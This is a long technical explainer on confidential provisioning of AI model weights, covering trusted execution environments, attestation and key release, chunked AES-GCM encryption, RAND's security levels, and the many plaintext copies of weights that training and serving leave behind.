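# Confidential provisioning of AI model weights: leaving no unencrypted copy outside protected hardware

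## What confidential provisioning is and why a leftover copy matters

Confidential provisioning delivers an AI model to the machines that will run it without letting the people who operate those machines read it. The model's owner encrypts the finished weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and arranges for only protected hardware to obtain the key. The technique is part of confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it, as well as when it is stored on a disk or sent over a network. However, if the model was produced on ordinary machines and an unencrypted copy remains there, a thief can steal that copy without having to break into the protected hardware.

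### What a thief gets

A model consists of its weights and its architecture, which is the order and layout of the mathematical operations that use the weights. Anyone who has both can run the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

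The weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but still needs the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. These prices are old by now, but the argument depends only on the gap between them.

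No one can undo a theft of model weights. An organisation can change a stolen password or revoke a stolen certificate, but stolen weights keep working, in as many copies as the thief makes and without the owner's monitoring or restrictions. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. For the same reason, guarding copies of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them.

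### Why the weights have to be decrypted

Encrypting a model's weights on disk is routine, but running the model while they stay encrypted is hard. In simplified form, one layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers *x* and computes *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of additional weights and *f* is a fixed function. The processor needs the actual values in *W* to do the multiplication. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data, would remove that need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed large models need.

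The plaintext weights must be in some computer's memory whenever the model answers a question. On an ordinary server, the operating system can read that memory, and so can an administrator who controls the operating system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. Its debugging features are switched off so that nobody can watch or alter the program inside. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are two of the processor technologies that provide TEEs.

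Suppose a company has finished a model and wants to run it on a server that it rents from a cloud provider. The company is the model owner. The cloud provider is the service provider, the organisation that operates the machine. Delivery could go like this:

1. The owner generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it, then encrypts the data key with another key, the wrapping key. The name for this arrangement is envelope encryption. Both encrypted items can go into the provider's ordinary storage. The wrapping key stays in a key management system (KMS), a service that holds keys and controls who may use them.
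2. The server starts a TEE and loads a small program into it, whose job is to decrypt the model and run it. The hardware computes a measurement of that program: a hash, meaning a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. Inside the TEE, the program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key. That statement is the attestation.
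4. The program sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the KMS, which verifies the signature and compares the measurement with its key-release policy, the list of conditions an attestation must satisfy. If everything matches, the KMS decrypts the data key, re-encrypts it with the program's public key and sends it back.
5. The program recovers the data key with the private key, which has never left the TEE. It decrypts the weights and loads the model.

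The provider has stored the weights, carried them over its network and supplied the processor that ran them, without being able to read them. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) built a working version of nearly the same sequence, described in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They used an encrypted model, sample health data and an Intel TDX virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud. Their measurements cover the firmware, the bootloader and the operating system as well as the application. They claim only that the key stays hidden "under normal operation", on a platform that its operator has patched and that has passed attestation.

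Attestation establishes which code is running, but not that the code is harmless, so somebody has to read the program before putting its measurement on the approved list. According to *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic's post about the white paper, the decision whether an environment is trusted "ultimately rests on the keyserver".

### The gap before provisioning

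Step 1 of the example assumes that the owner has the weights in plaintext. Somebody ran the last training job, perhaps merged two versions of the model or rounded its numbers to save memory, and saved the result. These last steps that change the weights are called finalisation. Provisioning comes next, and means encrypting the finished weights and arranging for an approved TEE to obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if finalisation happens outside a TEE, the model exists unencrypted outside the TEE before provisioning, for example in the owner's storage.

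Encryption alone does not remove the plaintext copy, because a program that encrypts a file ordinarily writes a new file and leaves the old one. In the example, the owner would then have an encrypted model that only an attested TEE can open and, on another machine, an unencrypted copy of the same model. A thief who gains access to that other machine can take the model without going through the KMS or satisfying the key-release policy. The exposure lasts for the provisioning window, the time from the first plaintext copy of the finished weights outside a TEE to the destruction of the last one. If nobody destroys the last one, the window lasts as long as the weights are worth stealing.

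Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer two remedies, for cases in which the weights must stay confidential during or immediately after training, possibly even from the model owner:

- "Best-effort secure training and immediate destruction": the owner hardens the security controls on the servers and workloads that train the model, finalise its weights and provision it. Upon provisioning, the owner destroys the unencrypted parameters, because a surviving copy could be an easier target for theft.
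- "Confidential training and provisioning": the owner performs the training and finalisation steps inside a TEE, and provisions the model for confidential inference from within that TEE.

Immediate destruction still involves a provisioning window, which is meant to be short and well guarded, whereas confidential training is meant to avoid one altogether. The white paper calls immediate destruction "best-effort", which is fair because administrators can read the memory of even a hardened server.

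These remedies take up two short items in *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 32-page white paper that covers the model's confidentiality only during inference, the running of a finished model to produce answers. Its scope excludes training and fine-tuning, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat the confidentiality of the weights. They call the pre-provisioning problem "adjacent, and crucial" but place it beyond the scope of the system they describe, along with the design of a TEE for training. The white paper is therefore a good source for the existence of the gap and the two ways of dealing with it, but it gives no procedure for destroying copies and no design for finishing a model in a TEE. Anthropic described even the inference work as early research, too early to forecast specific designs or features.

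### RAND's security levels and what they ask of a TEE

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest preventing a model's owner from accessing its weights if the model needs "SL4 or SL5", the top two of five security levels that RAND defined. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers running untargeted attacks |
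| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable nation-states, in the handful of operations to which they give top priority |

RAND is less confident about the higher security levels. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations in question, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND also reported that its experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

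They did agree about confidential computing. RAND lists it as an SL4 measure, to be used "when available", with three conditions. The TEE must include protections against physical attacks. The weights must be encrypted with a key that is generated in the TEE and stored only there. And the TEE must run only prespecified, audited and signed code, which decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs only the model's response. These conditions also apply to SL5, because each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

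The white paper's summary of these conditions is accurate but a little looser than RAND's text, and the difference matters in two places. The example above would fail RAND's key condition, because the owner generated the data key outside the TEE and an external KMS holds the wrapping key. RAND's code condition for SL4 forbids code that outputs weights, which suits a TEE that only runs a finished model. A TEE that trains a model has to send the weights out in encrypted form so that they can be deployed. Anyone using confidential training to reach SL4 would therefore have to adapt the condition, presumably to allow encrypted weights out and nothing else.

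When RAND wrote in mid-2024, confidential computing on GPUs, the processors that run most large models, lacked physical protection. A year later, Anthropic still planned to rely on its compute providers for physical security at the datacentre and for the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, because the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. This may be a sensible interim step, but it does not meet RAND's condition on physical protection.

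SL5 also requires every copy of the weights to be kept either in a completely isolated network or inside a purpose-built tamperproof device, modelled on the hardware security modules that guard high-value cryptographic keys. The device would hold the weights themselves, not only their key, and would permit only fine-tuning and inference. RAND expected training to take place in the isolated network, with no more than 50 gigabytes of data leaving per month. If the owner cannot train the model inside the device, staff must load the weights into it within the isolated network, and it is the only storage device that may then leave. At this level, RAND thus addresses the provisioning gap by confining the readable weights. This differs from both of the white paper's remedies, but an owner could combine it with either.

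In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable and knew of no existing device of the kind it described. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a datacentre standard built on RAND's definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, chip providers and datacentre operators, that is developing a technical roadmap and standard.

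The matching conclusions of the RAND report and the white paper should not count as two independent findings, because Dan Lahav, a co-author of the RAND report, is chief executive of Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs).

### Additional, less secure copies

RAND's report lists 38 ways of stealing weights. One of them, "Additional (Less Secure) Copies of Sensitive Data", covers leftover copies and belongs to a category of attacks that bypass the main security system. The attacker looks for a copy that the security team guards less well than the main one, or does not know about. Such copies may be deliberate, like backups and researchers' local copies, or accidental, like files left over from training or a copy that a researcher meant to be temporary.

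RAND cites cases from outside AI: a stolen laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had records on 17.5 million people, Uber's database backups in a less secure environment that attackers exploited, and companies that discarded hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. These cases cannot show how often model weights leak this way, but they do show that well-resourced organisations lose track of copies, and the same could happen to a file of weights. A frontier model's weights can run to terabytes, which makes a copy easier to notice. But RAND warns that a thief may need only four bits of each weight, and perhaps only a portion of the weights, to get a dangerous model.

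RAND points out that even when a system is comprehensively secured, a thief can still steal the weights from a less secure copy. RAND's countermeasures mostly restrict and track copies. At SL2, an organisation either prevents non-compliant copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, limits the ability to copy them to 20 people and requires several people, including a key executive, to approve each full copy. Destroying the unencrypted copy outside protected hardware during provisioning goes further, because it leaves no such copy to steal.

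### Hidden from whom?

Whether an owner needs to go that far depends on who the encryption is meant to keep out. People use "confidential model" for three different aims.

In the running example, the owner wants to hide the weights from a cloud provider. The owner can keep a plaintext copy on its own premises without weakening this protection, because the provider has no access there. But if the owner trains or stores the model with the same provider, the plaintext copy is on the machines that the TEE is supposed to make safe. The owner then has to remove it from those machines, though not necessarily from everywhere.

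When a customer hosts the model on its own premises, the owner wants to sell the use of the model without handing over the model itself. The customer can open the server's case, so physical protection of the TEE matters more here than in the cloud. The owner's plaintext copies again don't matter, because the customer has no access to them.

Hiding the weights from the owner's own staff is the only one of the three aims that requires the owner to get rid of its plaintext copies, or never to create any. An engineer with access to the training cluster's storage could take a plaintext copy from there without attacking a TEE in a datacentre, and so could an outsider who has taken over that engineer's account. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as them. An AI developer worried about state-backed theft therefore has reason to pursue this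 aim even if it trusts its employees.

One milder version, at RAND's SL3, lets the weights remain but stops even authorised staff from reading them directly. For instance, researchers might run any code they like on a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes of output an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Even this restriction is a real burden, because many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), depend on full access to the weights. An owner that destroys its last readable copy also takes that access away from its own researchers, unless it has first built them a way to work inside the TEE.

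## Where unencrypted copies of the weights arise

A large training run leaves hundreds of unencrypted copies of the weights, and the owner can destroy only those it knows about. Engineers save the model's state every hour or two in case hardware fails, and researchers load these saved states on other machines to test the model before training ends. The first unencrypted copies therefore appear weeks or months before the finished model, and some are nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

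### Checkpoints and the optimiser state

A checkpoint is a saved state from which training can resume. In large runs, thousands of GPUs work in step, so one faulty GPU can stop them all. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyzes a smaller run. Lablup makes software for managing GPU clusters.

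A checkpoint is much larger than the model because it also contains the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages, called moments, for every weight. One is of recent gradients, which measure how a change in the weight would change the model's error, and the other is of their squares. The checkpoint usually also contains a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to register in the faster 16-bit copy used for most of the arithmetic.

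For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the sizes work out as follows:

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits (working copy) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy at 32 bits | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two Adam moments at 32 bits | 8 | 8 TB |
| Full checkpoint (working copy, master copy and moments) | 14 | 14 TB |
| Ten full checkpoints | | 140 TB |

The owner might deploy a file of 1 or 2 TB and still have 140 TB of checkpoints in storage. Each checkpoint contains the weights twice, as a working copy and a master copy. If an engineer deletes the working copy but keeps the optimiser state so that training can resume later, a thief can still recover the model by rounding the master copy in that state to 16 bits.

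Published figures are close to 14 bytes per parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 12 bytes each, counting only the master copy and the moments. Lablup measured 1,295 GB for a model with 102 billion parameters, or 12.7 bytes each. The figure depends on the optimiser. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) used the Muon optimiser for most of their model, partly because it keeps one moment instead of two, which saves 4 bytes per parameter.

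### How many checkpoints a run keeps

Lablup's data cover 55 days of training Solar Open, a model by the Korean company Upstage, on 60 machines with eight GPUs each. Lablup detected 523 checkpoint saves, about one every 2.2 hours for most of the period. Over the same period, shared storage use grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, which Lablup attributes mainly to accumulating checkpoints. Each checkpoint was 1,295 GB, so all 523 would take up about 677 TB. If checkpoints made up nearly all of the growth, the team kept almost 400 of them, or about three-quarters.

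Engineers also have a reason to save more often. A standard formula for the best interval between saves is *T* = √(2*δM*), where *δ* is the time one save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. In Solar Open's main phase, a save took about 18 seconds and failures came about every 56 hours, which gives an interval of 45 minutes. The team saved only a third as often. Inclusion AI's *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, reports that the developers saved the largest model, Ling-1T, every 48 minutes after cutting the time for a save from 269 seconds to 30. Ling-1T has 1 trillion parameters, the same size as the example above.

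That pace produces 30 checkpoints a day. At 14 bytes per parameter they would fill 420 TB, so a developer has to keep deleting most of them. The ones that remain are whichever checkpoints the retention rules exempted, plus any that someone copied elsewhere before they were deleted.

Some newer methods save less data at a time, which makes the copies harder to recognise. *TierCheck* (2026) occasionally stores a full checkpoint and, in between, stores small files that record only the changes. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves a layer of the network only once it has changed significantly, and rebuilds the full state from the latest saved version of each layer. The model is then spread across several files rather than contained in any single recent one.

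### Copies for averaging, testing and reinforcement learning

Developers also make new sets of weights out of old ones. Inclusion AI produced its final base model by averaging the weights of the 32 checkpoints with the best validation results from the last stage of pre-training. This replaced the usual gradual lowering of the learning rate (the size of the training steps) at the end. Anyone who has those checkpoints and the averaging coefficients can compute the base model exactly. At 16 bits per weight, the 32 checkpoints would take up 64 TB for the weights alone. Inclusion AI also averaged recent checkpoints during training to get steadier test results, so such averages can exist long before the final one.

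Testing puts copies of the weights on other machines. Inclusion AI evaluated checkpoints while training was running. Because a trillion-parameter model does not fit on one machine, each test loaded the checkpoint across several machines, which the software assigned as needed.

The report on a much smaller model, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), shows how many copies of one checkpoint can arise. The training software renamed its latest checkpoint at every save, so a script first gave the files a second name on the same disk (a hard link) to keep them, then copied them to another location. The developers converted some of the checkpoints to a different file format and tested them on other machines. One saved state had become an original with two names, a copy and a converted version. Deleting one of the original's names would not have removed the data, because a file system keeps hard-linked data until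 the last name is deleted.

Reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, creates more copies. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, so it usually runs on separate machines with their own copies of the weights. Yao and He trained a 125-billion-parameter model on one machine while three others ran six inference engines. Each engine held a complete copy of the model across four GPUs. The expert layers, which contain most of the weights, took up 225 GiB in each copy. The training machine sent updated weights to the engines during the run.

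Researchers also make working copies of the weights. A researcher may export a checkpoint to compare two fine-tuning methods or investigate a strange answer, then leave it in a personal directory. Unlike regular checkpoints, these copies aren't made on a schedule. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes targeting extra, less secure copies like these.

### Copies for serving

Engineers usually convert the finished weights before deploying them. They may quantise the weights (round each one to 8 or 4 bits) and re-shard them (divide them differently among GPUs). Some inference software also compiles the model for a particular type of GPU and caches the result to speed up the next start. Depending on the software, that cache can include the weights.

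These versions may look nothing like the original file. In Yao and He's model, each expert layer is 640 columns wide. Splitting a layer over four GPUs gives each GPU 160 columns, which the inference software pads to 256 because it works in multiples of 128. The weights are the same, but they take up 1.6 times the space. A search for files with the original's size or hash would miss re-sharded, quantised and converted copies.

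### Copies that systems make unasked

Storage and operating systems make further copies to protect data or save time, without anybody requesting a copy of the model.

| Copy | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Storage replica | The storage system writes the same data to several drives or sites in case one fails |
| Snapshot | The file system preserves its state at a given moment, including files that someone deletes later |
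| Object version | Cloud storage with versioning switched on keeps the old contents when someone overwrites or deletes a file |
| Backup | A scheduled job copies whole directories to another system |
| Page cache | The operating system keeps recently used file data in spare memory |
| Swap | The operating system moves data from memory to disk when memory runs short |
| Crash dump | The system writes a failed program's memory to a file so that engineers can find the fault |
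| CPU memory | Training software holds weights here before saving them, or when they do not fit on the GPU |
| GPU memory | Each group of GPUs that trains or runs the model holds its own set of weights |

Lablup's measurements include several examples of these. Solar Open's training divided the model among ten machines and repeated the arrangement six times, so GPU memory held six sets of weights. Before each save, the machines copied the state into buffers in ordinary memory, up to 48 GB per machine, which they reserved at the start and reused every time. When training restarted, some data came from page cache that had survived the previous session, so ending the training program had not cleared from memory everything it had read. When another machine had a GPU memory error, the volume of data going from memory to storage jumped. Lablup suspects that the operating system was writing out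 unsaved file data after the program died, but could not establish the cause.

Some of these copies are easier to prevent than to find. Yao and He kept the optimiser state in main memory because it did not fit on the GPUs. At first they used memory that the operating system can move to disk (swap), and one optimiser step took over a minute. They switched to "pinned" memory, which the operating system cannot swap out, and the time fell to about 12 seconds. They did this for speed, but pinning also keeps that data out of swap.

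An owner that rents its machines cannot see some of the unencrypted copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even a cloud provider whose staff cannot log in to a customer's virtual machine typically has administration interfaces that can duplicate it. Five organisations ran the Solar Open cluster together, including the model's developer, the cloud operator and the storage supplier. To speed up the start of training, they changed the storage to asynchronous deletion, in which the delete command finishes before the storage system has removed the data. In a set-up like this, the model's developer would have to ask its partners which replicas and snapshots exist, and when a deleted file has actually been removed.

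### What counts as a copy

A plaintext copy is any unencrypted copy of the weights, or of data from which someone can rebuild them. Files that yield a slightly different model from the final one are harder to classify. A slight difference will not matter to a thief, so these files should be judged by how much of the model's capability they provide and how easily the thief could add the rest.

A checkpoint from just before the end of a training stage can easily stand in for that stage's final weights. Solar Open's usual gap between saves was less than 0.2% of the 55 days that Lablup observed. A checkpoint can also be usable when its layers were saved at different times. *LayerCheck* combines such layers and reports no measurable loss of quality after training resumed from them, in the settings its developers tested.

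The value to a thief of a checkpoint from before a late stage is harder to judge, because a short stage can make a large difference. Inclusion AI compared base models trained with and without examples of step-by-step reasoning, which it introduced in a stage that covered about 3% of the training text. The examples raised its smallest model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 2% to 44%, and Ling-1T's score on another mathematics test from 67% to 83%. A thief with a checkpoint from before that stage would have a noticeably weaker model but would avoid having to do about 97% of the pre-training.

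A thief who steals the base model and can do some post-training gets most of the value of the finished model. The base version of Ling-1T scored 91% on C-Eval, a Chinese-language test of general knowledge, against 92% for the finished model. The gaps were larger on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam across many subjects (68% against 82%), and on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH (34% against 74%). These gaps are approximate because the two versions were not tested under identical conditions, but they suggest that the base model already has most of the knowledge and that post-training adds much of the ability to work through difficult problems.

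A base model and a small adapter together are an exact copy of the fine-tuned model. Some fine-tuning methods leave a table of weights *W* unchanged and learn two thin tables, *B* and *A*, which form the adapter. The fine-tuned layer then uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns and the thin tables have a width of 16, the adapter is 0.4% of the size of *W*. Anyone who has both files can combine them to get the fine-tuned model, so an owner that destroys the merged model but keeps the base model and the adapter still has a complete copy.

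The evidence that quantised versions stay accurate is better for 8 bits than for 4. Inclusion AI ran most of Ling-1T's large matrix multiplications at 8 bits during training, and over 900 billion tokens the model's error stayed within 0.25% of a comparison run at 16 bits. A model rounded only after training might lose more accuracy, because it has not learned with the rounding in place. This result does not extend to 4 bits, where the loss of accuracy depends on the model and the rounding method. But an owner that serves a 4-bit version to its customers evidently finds it good enough to sell. At 4 bits the trillion-parameter model would take up about 0.5 TB, a quarter of the size of the 16-bit file.

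### Keeping an inventory from the start of training

An owner who waits until the model is ready to deploy to look for copies has to reconstruct months of saving, copying and converting. File names and sizes are little help, and hashes find only exact duplicates. In the *Agaram 2.5B* run, the developers checked a converted checkpoint against the original and found the same most likely next token at every position, despite the different file format. Recording where each file came from is the reliable way to identify such copies.

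The inventory of copies has to begin with the first checkpoint. Each time a program saves, converts, averages or loads the weights, it should record the new copy's location, its source files and whether it is encrypted. When several files make up one model, as with an adapter or the layers in *LayerCheck*, the record has to link them.

When it is time to destroy the copies, the owner can trace the finished model back to its sources, then trace each source forward to everything else made from it. For Ling-1T, this would lead from the finished model to the base model, then to the 32 averaged checkpoints, and then to the machines that had loaded each checkpoint for testing. The records should list machines as well as files, because page cache, swap and crash dumps can also hold weights. They should also be stored off the training machine. For much of the *Agaram 2.5B* run, the script copied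 only the checkpoints off the machine, and the logs existed nowhere else. The machine shut itself down permanently after training, so the logs would have been lost if nobody had noticed that they weren't being copied.

Developers already do something similar for training data. Inclusion AI manages its data processing as version-controlled code so that it can trace each dataset to its origins. Extending this to weights would cover every copy made with the official tools, but it would miss checkpoints that a researcher copies by hand, unless the storage system blocks such copies or at least logs them. Snapshots and backups also happen outside the training software, so the owner has to get records of them from whoever runs the storage, or switch both off for the directories that hold weights.

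## Encrypting the weights and delivering them to a TEE

Once the owner has a finished model and a record of its copies, it can prepare one copy for delivery. The 1-trillion-parameter model from earlier is a 2 TB file at 16 bits per weight, and the owner wants to run it on someone else's server, the host. We assume an attacker controls the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also assume this in their threat model, where the attacker has complete control of every machine and storage bucket outside the TEE.

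### Encrypting the file in chunks

The owner's program generates a random data key, splits the file into chunks and encrypts each chunk with AES-GCM, a widely used method of authenticated encryption. Each encryption produces ciphertext and a short tag. If anyone changes even one bit of the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches, and decryption returns an error instead of data.

AES-GCM cannot encrypt a 2 TB file in a single call. For each call, the program chooses a nonce, a number that it must never use twice with the same key. For each 16-byte block of the file, GCM combines the nonce with a new counter value, encrypts the result to produce 16 random-looking bytes, and uses them to mask the block. The counter has 32 bits, so it runs out after about 4.3 billion blocks. The US standard for GCM, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), therefore limits each call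 to 2^39 − 256 bits, 32 bytes short of 64 GiB, and the example file is 29 times that long.

With chunks of 64 MiB, the file needs 29,803 calls, each with its own nonce. Dworkin recommends 96-bit nonces and requires the probability of reusing one with the same key to be at most 2^-32, or about one in 4 billion. If the program picks *n* nonces at random, the probability of a repeat is roughly *n*²/2^97. For 29,803 nonces, that is about 6 in 10^21, far below the limit.

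The usual rule of at most 2^32 random nonces per key follows from the same formula. With 2^32 nonces, the probability of a repeat is 2^-33, just under Dworkin's limit. Amazon Web Services (AWS) avoids the nonce rule in its own KMS by deriving a fresh key for every encryption from the stored key and a 128-bit random number.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights are so large that encrypting them is more likely than other uses to exceed a cipher's limits, especially if an owner encrypts many models with one key. The risk depends on the chunk size. With 64 MiB chunks, the owner could encrypt the example model with one key about 144,000 times before reaching the limit of 2^32 calls, but with 4 KiB chunks, the owner would pass it during the ninth encryption. Using a new data key for each version of the model avoids the problem and lets the program use the chunk number as the nonce.

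Two chunks encrypted with the same key and nonce have the same mask, so anyone who combines the two ciphertexts cancels the mask and learns how the chunks differ. Wherever one chunk contains zeros, the other's weights become readable. Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, a proposed design for decrypting weights on small devices, shows that this leak affects any scheme that reuses its counter on weight tables with many zeros. Dworkin warns that repeating a nonce even once may also let an attacker forge ciphertext that passes the tag check.

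All this happens on the owner's machine, so an attacker on the host has seen nothing yet, but one on the owner's machine would see both the plaintext file and the data key.

### Wrapping the key and signing a manifest

The KMS now encrypts the data key with the wrapping key. The encrypted key is small enough to send with the model, and the owner's program can erase its own copy of the data key.

The tags protect each chunk separately, so a host could still swap two chunks or leave one out. To prevent swaps, the program can attach the model's name, version and chunk number to each chunk as additional authenticated data, which GCM uses to compute the tag but does not encrypt. To prevent omissions, the owner signs a manifest that lists the version, the number of chunks and the hash of each chunk in order. With 32-byte hashes, the list is less than 1 MB.

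The program in the TEE checks the manifest's signature with the owner's public key. That key must be part of the measured code or configuration, because otherwise the host could supply its own manifest and a matching public key. A valid signature does not prove that the manifest is current, so the host can still supply an old model with its original manifest. To retire a version, the owner must make the KMS refuse to release that version's data key.

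The ciphertext, the wrapped data key and the manifest can go into untrusted storage. An attacker who reads the storage learns the model's size, since GCM ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext. For example, 2 TB of ciphertext strongly suggests a trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The attacker can also delete or corrupt chunks, which stops the model from loading but reveals no weights.

Copying the ciphertext is a more serious threat. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a thief can store it until there is a way to decrypt it, such as a later break-in at the KMS, an advance in cryptanalysis or a quantum computer. The owner cannot recover the stolen copy, so the owner must protect the keys for as long as the weights are worth stealing, even after a month-long use of that server ends.

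### Releasing the key to one running program

The key release follows the same steps as in the earlier rented-server example, with a random challenge added. The TEE is on the attacker's machine, so the attacker relays every message to or from it.

1. The host loads the decryption program into a TEE. The attacker can read the whole program, since its code is normally not secret, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore insist that it contain none of the owner's secrets. Altering the program would change its measurement.
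2. The program asks the KMS for a challenge, a random number that the KMS will accept only once. The attacker may see the challenge or block it. Knowing it is of no use.
3. The hardware signs the attestation, which now contains the challenge as well as the measurement and the program's temporary public key. The attacker can read and copy the attestation, but replacing the public key with another one would invalidate the signature.
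4. The KMS checks the attestation, including the challenge and whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind the signature. The attacker learns only whether the KMS accepted.
5. The KMS sends back the data key, encrypted with that public key. The attacker sees a short ciphertext but does not have the private key that opens it.
6. The program fetches the chunks, checks each one against the manifest and its tag, and decrypts it. The attacker sees which chunks the program requests and when, but not their decrypted contents.
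7. The program sends the weights to the GPU. What the attacker sees here depends on the GPU.

The challenge ensures that the evidence describes the machine as it is now, rather than before someone downgraded its firmware or switched on debugging. Even without the challenge, an attacker who replayed last month's attestation could not open the KMS's reply, because the private key matching the attestation's public key disappeared with the TEE that created it. The key-release policy also has to reject any TEE that runs in debug mode.

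All seven steps rely on the hardware's signing key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can forge an attestation. They also rely on whoever controls the KMS, who could change the policy.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic of a large model and keep the weights in their own memory, so protecting the CPU alone would leave the weights readable on the way to the GPU and in its memory.

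Naskar recovered every weight of three small neural networks, byte for byte, from an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small device with no such protection whose CPU and accelerator share the same memory. He needed only ordinary administrator rights and no software exploit. The attack does not carry over directly to datacentre GPUs, which have separate memory, but the host still controls an unprotected GPU.

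Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of including a GPU. In the better one, the GPU has its own TEE, isolates its memory, switches off debugging features and performance counters, and signs its own attestation. The KMS can release the data key directly to this GPU, in which case the CPU only passes on ciphertext and does not need a TEE. Alternatively, a TEE on the CPU can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the GPU.

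Designs built on NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs use the second method. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the CPU's TEE encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU over the PCIe bus. The GPU then decrypts them into a protected region of its memory, which hardware firewalls block the host from accessing. An attacker who watches the bus sees only ciphertext. However, the weights are in plaintext inside the CPU's TEE before the transfer, so a flaw in either the CPU's TEE or the GPU's could expose them.

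The weaker approach attaches an ordinary GPU to a CPU's TEE. Hardware may restrict the GPU so that only the TEE can use it, or the owner may treat the whole virtual machine, including the GPU, as the TEE. Either way, the weights cross the bus unencrypted, so this approach is a poor choice for an owner worried about someone tapping the bus. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that it is "not airtight" and that the accelerator still needs isolated, encrypted memory and disabled debugging. Treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE also lets an attacker look for flaws in an entire operating system.

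#### Attesting the CPU and the GPU together

If the key-release policy checked only the CPU, the host could attach a GPU with its protection switched off, so the KMS needs evidence from both. NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU uses it to sign a report on its own state. NVIDIA's verification service checks that report and the measurements from the CPU's TEE against a list of known-good values.

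Both reports should also be tied to the same challenge. Otherwise an attacker might combine a genuine report from a protected GPU in one machine with a CPU report from another machine whose GPU is unprotected.

#### Links between GPUs

The 2 TB model takes up 250 GB on each of eight GPUs, before any working memory. During inference, the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, and they may also exchange weights while loading or rearranging the model. The June 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of the links between GPUs and treats the accelerator as a single device.

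Hardware has since filled part of that gap. NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 systems encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, for up to eight GPUs. The cloud company Corvex (2026) announced in March that it had put this into production on the B200, with attestation of both CPU and GPU. NVIDIA's next-generation system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink connections between them.

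When a model runs across several eight-GPU machines, the traffic between them still needs protection. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves connections between applications outside the protected boundary and makes the applications responsible for encrypting them. An owner that overlooks this could release the key to several correctly attested machines, which then send parts of the model to each other unencrypted.

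### What the protection costs

NVIDIA published its own measurements for Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, at 8 bits per weight. It ran the model on an HGX B300 server with and without confidential computing, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how much confidential computing reduced throughput per GPU for answers of 1,024 tokens.

| Simultaneous requests | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
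|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
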